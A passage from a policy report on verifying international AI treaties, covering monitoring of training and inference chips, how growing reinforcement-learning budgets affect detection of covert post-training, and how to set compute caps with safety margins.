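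Neither check shows what happens to a rollout afterwards. To learn that, the verifier has to monitor the chips that update weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes re-running randomly chosen stretches of training between two saved copies of the weights, and suggests requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. To check one step of declared RL, the verifier would have to repeat a sample of the rollouts, score them again and recalculate the weight update. Some RL systems generate rollouts with slightly old weights, as INTELLECT-2 did, so the record would also have to identify which version of the weights generated each rollout.

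A verifier can require a developer to put pretraining data in a random order, which makes a false training record much harder to construct. This safeguard does not carry over to RL, where the model generates its data as it learns, so nobody can fix the order in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier might instead examine how the model generated the data.

Training also requires more monitoring equipment than inference. For inference, Cankaya would divide a data center into groups of a few hundred chips and tap the links that carry text and files. Chips that train together exchange much more data, so one group might have to include the whole cluster. Otherwise, the links between chips would have to be tapped too. The traffic through one of those taps could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so they would probably record only random samples.

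### Two designs for states that don't trust each other

Re-running another state's work requires a computer that the operator trusts not to leak secrets and the verifier trusts to give correct results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Cankaya points out that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

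Cankaya's system tries to avoid the problem. The sealed room would contain at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters would all repeat the same job and release a result only if their results matched. Both sides would need to trust only simple optical components, such as fibre splitters, which they could examine under a microscope.

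The six-layer scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on several different methods. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so if one fails, the others provide backup.

| | Six-layer scheme | Cankaya's low-trust system |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of evidence | Security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence | Network taps, with optional tests of what the chips hold in memory |
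| Smallest target | Work that occupies thousands of chips for months | A single pass through a model |
| Chips outside declared facilities | Covered by chip tracking, staff and intelligence | Left to other measures |
| Time to introduce | Staff-based layers could start soon; the technical layers need more research | Cankaya aims for weeks or months, using existing types of component |

Cankaya's system is better suited to detecting covert post-training in a known facility because it aims to identify individual computations. The layered scheme could catch a state that avoided the taps altogether, for example if a whistleblower reported it. A finished version of Cankaya's system could serve as the layered scheme's network-tap layer.

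Neither design exists as a complete system. Karvonen and colleagues have released working software for checking inference, and Cankaya has published the program for exact re-runs. Kimpson and others have tested power sensors on real chips. Commercial network taps are common. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic the way the system requires. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an architecture for a tap that would do this where a data center connects to the outside world. Engineers have yet to validate such a tap against a hostile state, and the sealed room is still only a design.

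Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They show cryptographically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing its private data. One existing method takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests were undeclared. However, these proofs work with whole numbers, and the problem of reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside one is still unsolved.

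Even a complete system would provide no direct evidence about chips outside monitored facilities. It could also miss violations inside them if a capable state bypassed the system's records or physical controls.

### Costs for companies and their customers

Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. These figures are targets, not estimates of the actual cost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing data would cost only around 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model.

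Privacy is a bigger problem, because operators would have to keep their customers' prompts, which may include medical records or classified intelligence. Some AI companies now offer to keep none of this data. Operators could delete the data after a few days, or let large customers store their own. An exemption for small customers would protect more people but leave more of the facility's work unchecked.

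Companies would also have to let machines trusted by a rival government work on their model weights, inside the companies' own buildings. Cankaya concedes that a leak of even a few bits from the sealed room could matter. The operator could check a copy of everything sent out, but both sides would still need cameras, guards and regular inspections. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, as the host's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout.

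Legitimate post-training would become less private too. The hospital's 10¹⁹ FLOP of fine-tuning in the earlier example takes about three H100-hours, so a verifier could ignore it. But a run just below the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours, and ten such runs would use about as much compute as the draft's whole post-training allowance. To keep the accounts accurate enough to detect a violation of that size, the verifier would have to make customers declare much of the post-training that the treaty lets them do without permission.

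## Whether growing reinforcement learning budgets make covert post-training easier to detect

A small run is the hardest kind to find, whether it takes place at a hidden site or inside a monitored facility. But RL runs at the leading AI companies are no longer small, which suggests a hopeful argument:

1. Leading companies' RL runs are growing towards the size of pretraining runs, or past it.
2. A covert run has to grow with them to be useful.
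3. Larger runs are easier to find.

If all three claims are true, covert post-training will gradually come to resemble the large runs that verification is best at catching.

### How fast RL budgets have grown

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates that the first reasoning models still used only about 1.01 times as much total training compute as their base models.

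DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is an early exception. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts its RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 20% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The estimate assumes about 2 trillion tokens of rollouts. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total is

8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is six times what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for post-training an existing model. Training R1 from V3, one of the best examples of how much post-training can improve a model, would therefore have broken the treaty.

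OpenAI increased its RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected that, at this pace, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs within about a year. RL growth would then have to slow to the rate for training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year. In June, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining.

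The first claim of parity came a month later, when xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI gave no FLOP figure, but Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company used ten times as much compute on RL as it had for Grok 3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and disclosed even less. Epoch AI is unsure of the exact numbers but thinks GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

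The 2026 figures are higher, but they measure different things. In a February interview, the data company Scale AI said that RL made up more than half of its training work, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026: *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). That is a share of one supplier's projects, not of compute.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has been more specific. It built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute. Composer 2.5 has the same base, and Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of its compute to additional training and RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* attributes the remaining 15% equally to Kimi K2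 and Kimi K2.5.

Those percentages allow a rough estimate of the absolute amount of compute. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that is 7.5% of the total, Cursor's own training took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and 340 times the draft's cap. The estimate assumes that Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP, and the total includes continued pretraining on code as well as RL.

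The most dramatic figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces its chart of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. In early 2024, pretraining took 67% of the total, and post-training, including RL, took 5%. By the end of 2026, the shares are 7% and 55%. (The later quarters are estimates.)

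The chart covers all of the two companies' compute, so it does not show that a typical RL run is now eight times the size of a pretraining run. A company can post-train one base model many times, and each new version adds to the RL total but not to the pretraining total. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o.

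Experiments by Shen and colleagues give some reason to expect RL's share of training compute to keep rising. They looked for the best way to divide a given compute budget between pretraining and RL. In their smallest chess model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. For budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, their scaling law predicted that the best share for RL would rise from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These results are for success on the first attempt at each puzzle. When the larger models had 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

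The first claim therefore looks right, although the ratio of RL to pretraining compute for any single leading model remains uncertain. But the scaling law describes how a developer doing both stages should divide its compute. A state that starts from a permitted model doesn't need to do the pretraining, so it can use all its compute for post-training, however much it has.

### Whether a covert run would have to keep up

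A state that wants to improve a model at tasks its developer has already trained heavily would indeed need a large run. In the law by Shen and colleagues, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. If the developer has already used *C*₀ FLOP of RL and the state adds *C*₁ with the same method, the gain is

*g* × log₁₀((*C*₀ + *C*₁) ÷ *C*₀),

where *g* is the number of points per tenfold increase. Take DeepSeek-R1, with *C*₀ at 6 × 10²³, and suppose that *g* is 4 points. Spending the draft's whole allowance of 10²³ FLOP would add less than 0.3 points. Adding 4 points would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The slope here is only an illustration and the law comes mainly from chess, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's published RL results follow a roughly similar curve. The more RL companies do before a treaty takes effect, the more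 expensive this kind of covert improvement becomes.

The result is very different for a task that the developer neglected. If the permitted model has had only 10²⁰ FLOP of relevant RL, the same 10²³ FLOP provides three tenfold increases, or 12 points. Such gaps are likely because RL carries over imperfectly from one task to another. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that RL generalises to some extent, but with fundamental limitations, and Kantrowitz expects companies' models to diverge as each company chooses what to train for.

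Leading companies also spend part of their budgets on training models across many fields. For Grok 4, xAI expanded its training data from mainly maths and code to many more fields. Lambert describes a method common in 2026 in which developers train a specialist model for each field and then distil the specialists into a single model. A state interested in one field would need to train only one specialist.

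However, a narrow goal can still take a lot of compute. Composer is only meant for programming, yet Cursor's training of it used far more compute than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. By the same percentages, Cursor used nearly twice as much of its own compute on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2, and scores on three coding benchmarks rose by 6 to 11 points. Some of that improvement may have come from better methods. A narrow goal helps a covert developer most when a modest gain in capability is enough to be dangerous.

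A follower can save much more by learning from the leader's model. Epoch AI compares R1 with two reasoning models whose developers first fine-tuned them on a stronger model's written reasoning:

- Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from R1's outputs. Its RL then took 140,000 H100-hours, or around 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of its base model's pretraining. Its benchmark scores are comparable to R1's.
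- Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, learned from OpenAI's o3-mini. Its RL took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pretraining, and it also scored well.

Nvidia matched R1 using about a sixth as much reinforcement learning, an amount close to the draft's cap. These reductions apply to abilities that another model can already demonstrate, so they are evidence about how much training a developer needs to match existing models, not to surpass them.

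Company accounts point in the same direction, though less clearly. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu report that over roughly the following year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, which is 23 to 35 times less. However, both companies were behind OpenAI, and part of the difference is the cost of working at the frontier.

If followers could skip most experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's high share looked like a sign of this, but about 40% of its training cost was for a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only guess within a factor of ten. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. (That figure is slightly too low, because they could not remove the video models' experiments from the total.)

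Better methods let every developer do RL with fewer resources. xAI says new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, published in August 2026, Feng and Bertoncini describe how their company, Applied Compute, runs RL on an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. With software improvements, each copy of the model in training needed about 40% fewer GPUs. On one difficult coding task, the model needed 50 steps of RL, completed within a day, to match the performance that a model about a tenth its size had reached after several days.

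Feng and Bertoncini say that larger models generally improve faster on new tasks. This agrees with the chess experiments and suggests that a better permitted model may need less RL to reach a given standard. But Applied Compute sells this training as a service and doesn't say how many GPUs either run used. Processing each token also takes more compute on a larger model, so a shorter run may not have used less compute in total.

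Lambert said in November 2026 that full post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pretraining was in early 2023. He means the complete process behind a leading general model, with long attempts, models that grade other models' work, and monitoring. Applied Compute trained a model for one task, so its result doesn't contradict his view. At Microsoft AI, which Lambert doesn't count as a frontier developer, the median software-engineering attempt in one RL run took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A university can't easily pay for millions of those. Lambert thinks money and commitment would solve the problem, and a large state has more of both than a university.

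The argument that growing RL budgets will make covert post-training easier to detect also assumes that companies will keep competing as they do now. Companies increase their RL budgets because their competitors do. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that new frontier abilities are likely to be widely available within a year. A model that stops improving therefore soon loses its value. But the draft treaty would also limit other members to 10²³ FLOP of post-training. A covert run would then only have to beat models that had largely stopped improving, so 2026 budgets would be a poor guide to how much compute it needed.

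### Why RL's share is a poor guide to detection

RL's share of training costs can rise without any increase in RL. To explain GPT-5, Epoch AI imagines a developer who spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. New reasoning methods then let the developer get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. Post-training's share of the cost rises from 1% to 9%, but an inspector would still have to find the same $2 million run.

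Detection depends on the absolute amount of compute. The first three rows of the table assume RL uses 20% as much compute as pretraining, the ratio estimated for R1. The fourth assumes it uses ten times as much. The chip numbers assume, as before, that the run lasts 30 days, that RL runs at 1 to 20% of an H100's top speed, and that each H100 needs about 1 kilowatt.

| Base model | Pretraining (FLOP) | RL as a share of pretraining | RL (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
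|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 20% | 1.7 × 10²² | 33 to 660 | 0.03 to 0.7 MW |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 20% | 6.6 × 10²³ | 1,300 to 26,000 | 1.3 to 26 MW |
| Very large | 10²⁶ | 20% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 39,000 to 780,000 | 39 to 780 MW |
| Small, with very heavy RL | 8.4 × 10²² | 1,000% | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1,600 to 33,000 | 1.6 to 33 MW |

If RL uses 20% as much compute as the rest of training for both models, RL on the very large model takes about 1,200 times as much compute as RL on the small one. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. RL on the very large model would need well over that much power, while RL on the small model would need far less. Even if RL makes up 91% of the small model's total training compute, it uses less than a twentieth as much compute as RL on the very large model, where RL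 is 17% of the total.

A run the size of Cursor's, about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be hard to hide. Even at 40% of the chips' top speed, which is good for pretraining and faster than RL usually runs, it would occupy about 33,000 H100s for a month and draw 33 MW. If a covert run had to be that large, there would be a strong argument that growing RL budgets make covert post-training easier to detect.

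For a run in the middle of the table, the number of chips needed depends heavily on how long the state can wait. R1-sized RL on DeepSeek-V3 would need only about 110 to 2,100 H100s if it were spread over a year instead of a month. Even 26,000 H100s are about 0.1% of the world's advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

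Detection also depends on which part of the run grows. In INTELLECT-2, an RL run conducted over the public internet, the central cluster that updated the weights did only about 18% of the computation. If a run ten times as large kept the same split, its central cluster would do 1.8 times as much computation as the entire original run. Longer tasks may shift even more of the computation to generating outputs. They also need practice environments, and Patel and Kourabi point out that most of these run on servers without AI chips, which a treaty based on counting AI chips would not cover.

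In a monitored facility, growth in RL budgets helps the verifier more. An RL run the size of R1's on DeepSeek-V3 would take at least 13% of a month's chip-hours at a site with 10,000 H100s. An accounting system with an error of 5% should detect that much unexplained time. But if the verifier can't tell rollouts from permitted inference, only the time spent on weight updates is unexplained. If the updates took 18% of the run's chip-hours, the unexplained time could be as little as 2.3% of the month's total, which is below the system's error.

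Growth in RL could also leave traces unrelated to chips. Patel and Kourabi say that setting up RL well takes much larger engineering teams than pretraining, and companies hire scientists to write difficult questions and the rubrics for marking the answers. A state that trained its model in many fields would need many such people, far more than a state with one narrow goal, and foreign intelligence services might learn of the training from one of them.

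### The data that would settle the question

Developers mostly report RL compute as shares or multiples, which a verifier can't convert into a number of chips. Nvidia's figure of 140,000 H100-hours is a rare exception. For each large RL run, a verifier would want to know the chip-hours, how they were divided between generating rollouts and updating weights, and how many chips had to be close together. Larger runs would be easier to find if the number of chips that had to be close together grew as fast as the whole run, but detection might hardly improve if nearly all the growth was in rollouts spread over many sites.

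A second set of measurements would test whether covert runs have to use more compute over time. Each year, researchers could take the same open-weight model and measure how much compute the latest published methods need to bring it to a fixed score on a dangerous task. They would have to do this both with and without a stronger model for it to learn from. CAISI and AISI already have suitable tests for cybersecurity. If the compute needed stayed level or rose, that would support the argument that growing budgets make covert runs easier to detect. MIRI cites a threefold fall each year for AI in general. At that rate, a run that takes 10²³ FLOP today would drop below the draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in just over two years, however much the leading companies were spending by then.

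Denain and Wu hope that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic will reveal more about what companies spend on compute. Those financial disclosures could improve estimates of leading companies' budgets, but they won't show how little compute a follower needs, which someone could learn only by doing the training.

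## Setting compute caps with a margin for worst-case post-training

Nobody has measured how little compute it would take to make a permitted model dangerous, so negotiators would have to set a treaty's caps without knowing. They could leave a margin by setting the caps so low that even the worst plausible post-training would not produce an unacceptable model.

### Working back from a dangerous ability

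The calculation needs a common unit for training, post-training and better methods. Researchers use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, meaning algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same ability with a fifth of the FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with that method counts as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Compute-equivalent gains put post-training and longer thinking on the same scale. A safe cap then has to satisfy

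*C* × *P* × *U* × *A*ᵗ < *D*

- *C* is the compute used to train the permitted model.
- *P* is the compute-equivalent gain from the most post-training that anyone could do, legally or unnoticed.
- *U* is the gain from better use, such as better prompts, tools and longer thinking.
- *A* is the factor by which methods improve each year, and *t* is the number of years the cap should last.
- *D* is the effective compute at which a model's abilities become unacceptable, measured in FLOP with the methods available when the treaty starts.

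Taking logarithms turns this into a subtraction from the dangerous level:

log *C* < log *D* − log *P* − log *U* − *t* × log *A*

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 10²⁷ FLOP, that post-training and better use are each worth a factor of 10, and that the cap should last two years. *C* can then be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if methods improve threefold a year, but it must stay below 10²³ FLOP if they improve tenfold a year, and below about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP if they improve sixtyfold. All three rates appear in published estimates.

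The inequality is only a rough guide. Reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model to make use of longer thinking, so *P* and *U* overlap, and multiplying them can count the same improvement twice. Gains also differ greatly between tasks. Toolformer's training was worth a factor of 21 on some benchmarks and nothing on translation, so negotiators would need separate estimates for each dangerous ability.

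The margin may need to allow more for better use of a model, such as letting it think for longer, than for post-training. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, finds that performance rises much faster with extra thinking than with extra RL. Treaties that leave inference on existing models unrestricted would not limit this part of the gain.

For a model that predates the treaty, *C* is already fixed, and negotiators can only limit its post-training. The limit has to keep *P* below *D* ÷ (*C* × *U* × *A*ᵗ). If this quotient is 1 or less, no post-training limit is low enough, and the treaty would have to ban the model itself, which is infeasible once its weights are public. The limit also has to be enforceable. If a state could use 10²⁴ FLOP unnoticed, a margin calculated for 10²³ FLOP is too small.

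### How the draft agreement chose its numbers

Scher and colleagues used their judgement to set thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for post-training older ones, and 10²² for monitoring. MIRI says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, but that "nobody knows" how high a cap would be too high.

MIRI also explains why *D* is hard to calculate. Scaling laws forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but someone would still have to work out what that means for its real-world abilities. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

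Given this uncertainty, MIRI would rather set the cap too low than too high. It judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI also thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years. It therefore set the main cap somewhat below the compute used to train near-frontier open models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

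MIRI calls the treaty a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts, and that any later illicit research won't make 10²² FLOP enough.

The monitoring threshold has a more practical basis. Scher and colleagues say models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to use that much by accident. They propose a separate post-training limit because states can't stop people from using published models but can prevent large modifications. Their commentary doesn't explain why the limit should be 10²³ FLOP rather than, say, 10²².

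That number becomes harder to defend the longer negotiations take. MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect in one to two years and left some room for methods to improve in the meantime. But the draft exempts every model that exists when the treaty takes effect. After a longer delay, those models will be more capable and may need less post-training to become dangerous.

### Caps in the other proposals

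Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Rule for post-training | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | No limit |
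| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No threshold | No separate rule | No limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability; no number | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate rule | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Four proposals on verification | No number | No number | No number | No number |

Only Scher and colleagues set a numerical limit on post-training. Under a general cap of 10²⁷ FLOP without such a limit, a state could legally give an old model 10,000 times as much further training as their draft allows.

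The speed limits in the last column restrict how quickly anyone could reach the cap. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about four months, and at 10¹⁹ it takes just over three years. But 10²³ FLOP takes less than three hours even at the slower speed, so neither limit would restrict post-training much.

### What 10²³ FLOP allows

The draft's post-training limit is a larger share of training compute for a mid-sized model than for a frontier model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The limit is 13% of that, compared with 0.1% for a frontier model that took 10²⁶ FLOP.

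The same amount of compute also covers fewer tokens for a larger model. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so 10²³ FLOP would fine-tune it on about 5.6 trillion tokens. The same compute would fine-tune a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on about 170 billion tokens. A fixed limit is therefore stricter for larger models, unlike the European Union's one-third rule, which allows them more compute. However, a larger model may need less improvement to become dangerous, and in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better-pretrained models gained more from each tenfold increase in RL.

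The time needed depends on how efficiently the chips run. The earlier figure of 73 days for 10²³ FLOP on 16 H100s follows from MIRI's calculation that these chips would need 730 days for 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, which equals their full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI assume that real training is much slower:

| Training | Share of top 16-bit speed | Time for 10²³ FLOP on 16 H100s |
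|---|---|---|
| Full use | 100% | 73 days |
| Fine-tuning | 15 to 35% | 7 to 16 months |
| RL | 5 to 20% | 1 to 4 years |

Their appendix uses 1 to 10% for RL, which would stretch the last row to between 2 and 20 years.

MIRI argues that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it. This is a reasonable defence of the cap on new models, but a weaker defence of the post-training limit, because fine-tuning on the same chips could reach that limit in months. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s. That would double all the durations in the table, but it would also require states to track many more small clusters.

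### How quickly the margin erodes

Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold margin would not last long:

| Annual gain | Where the figure comes from | A tenfold margin lasts | Effective compute of a 10²³ FLOP run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Lower published estimates | 25 months | 9 × 10²³ FLOP |
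| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20× | MIRI's best guess | 9 months | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60× | MIRI's higher headline result | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of the lower estimates, all about 3- or 4-fold a year. The higher ones come from MIRI, which compared models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI identified the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how quickly the compute required fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was roughly 60-fold.

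Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, so neither figure is precise. MIRI's best guess of 20-fold has an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Critics commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models owe part of their scores to longer thinking, which isn't counted in training compute. Yet one of these critics expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall about 13-fold within a year, so a threefold rate may be too low for this kind of progress.

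None of these rates measures *A* for post-training an old model. MIRI's compute data mostly cover pretraining, and better pretraining methods don't help a state that starts from a finished model. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

MIRI's figures also describe how quickly developers can match an ability that some model already has, which they can do partly by training on a stronger model's outputs. Under a treaty, a state could still train on the outputs of the best permitted models, but this would help much less in surpassing those models. If *D* lies well above today's frontier, the catch-up rates probably overstate how quickly a state could reach it.

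How much a compute cap would slow progress also depends on what causes the progress. Epoch AI thinks much of it may come from better data, or from methods that help more in larger runs. One experiment compared a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If larger runs follow the same pattern, a cap would itself slow progress, because nobody could use the runs in which such methods help most. It would do less to slow improvements in data, since permitted models can keep writing and filtering training text. The experiment used runs far smaller than any the treaty would regulate, so it is weak evidence on how much a cap would help.

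Progress in 2026 raises the same question. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured could mean that methods are improving faster. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research while also making its runs larger. A compute cap would have prevented the larger runs, but not the research.

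Pachocki argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared metric to inform safety standards. If a treaty limited loss instead of compute, a better pretraining method would bring a model closer to the limit even if the run used no more FLOP. A loss limit would avoid part of the erosion, but not the part that comes from better post-training or better ways of using the model.

### Restricting research

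One response to better post-training methods is to keep lowering the caps. If the methods improved tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²³ to 10²¹ FLOP after two years to preserve the original margin. At MIRI's price of about $1 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, 10²¹ FLOP would cost about $1,000. The head of the draft's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would expire after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

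Scher and colleagues warn that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across many sites and on designing better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

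They worry more about sudden advances than steady progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. They are especially worried about a future method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because it could make every permitted model more dangerous at once, with little warning and without anyone exceeding a cap.

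These restrictions would be hard to enforce through chips alone. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft's list of approved techniques wouldn't help either, because it applies only above 10²² FLOP.

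Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 possible measures, many of which target people and organisations, such as rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside AI companies.

Scher informally estimates that banning this research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10% of the previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold improvement that now takes one year would take 10 to 100 years. Progress would probably slow less than this, because a secret state programme could choose the most promising research and would have little reason to obey the ban.

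AI that can do AI research would weaken the restrictions much more. Scher expects such systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect, and points out that AI is easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. If a permitted model could do this work, a state could use it to improve *P* and *U* without training it further. Negotiators would therefore need an especially wide margin for this ability.

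### Objections to low caps

MIRI acknowledges that low caps would prevent useful work. To limit this loss, its proposal would keep existing models and small training runs legal and allow exceptions, which can cover even runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

This answer works for a hospital that needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to adapt a model to its records, but it is less convincing for companies that build products by extensive post-training. By the earlier estimates, DeepSeek used six times the limit for R1's RL, and Cursor used about 340 times the limit to turn an open model into its coding tool. Such companies would need an exception, which either the United States or China could veto. But Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that training for ordinary software work may also make a model better at hacking, so a blanket exception for commercial products would remove much of the margin.

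Low caps are also harder to verify. MIRI accepts that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. It says that it gave little weight to ease of monitoring, and that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

Arms control offers precedents for both approaches. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set limits so low that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties, but warships are much easier to count than small training runs.

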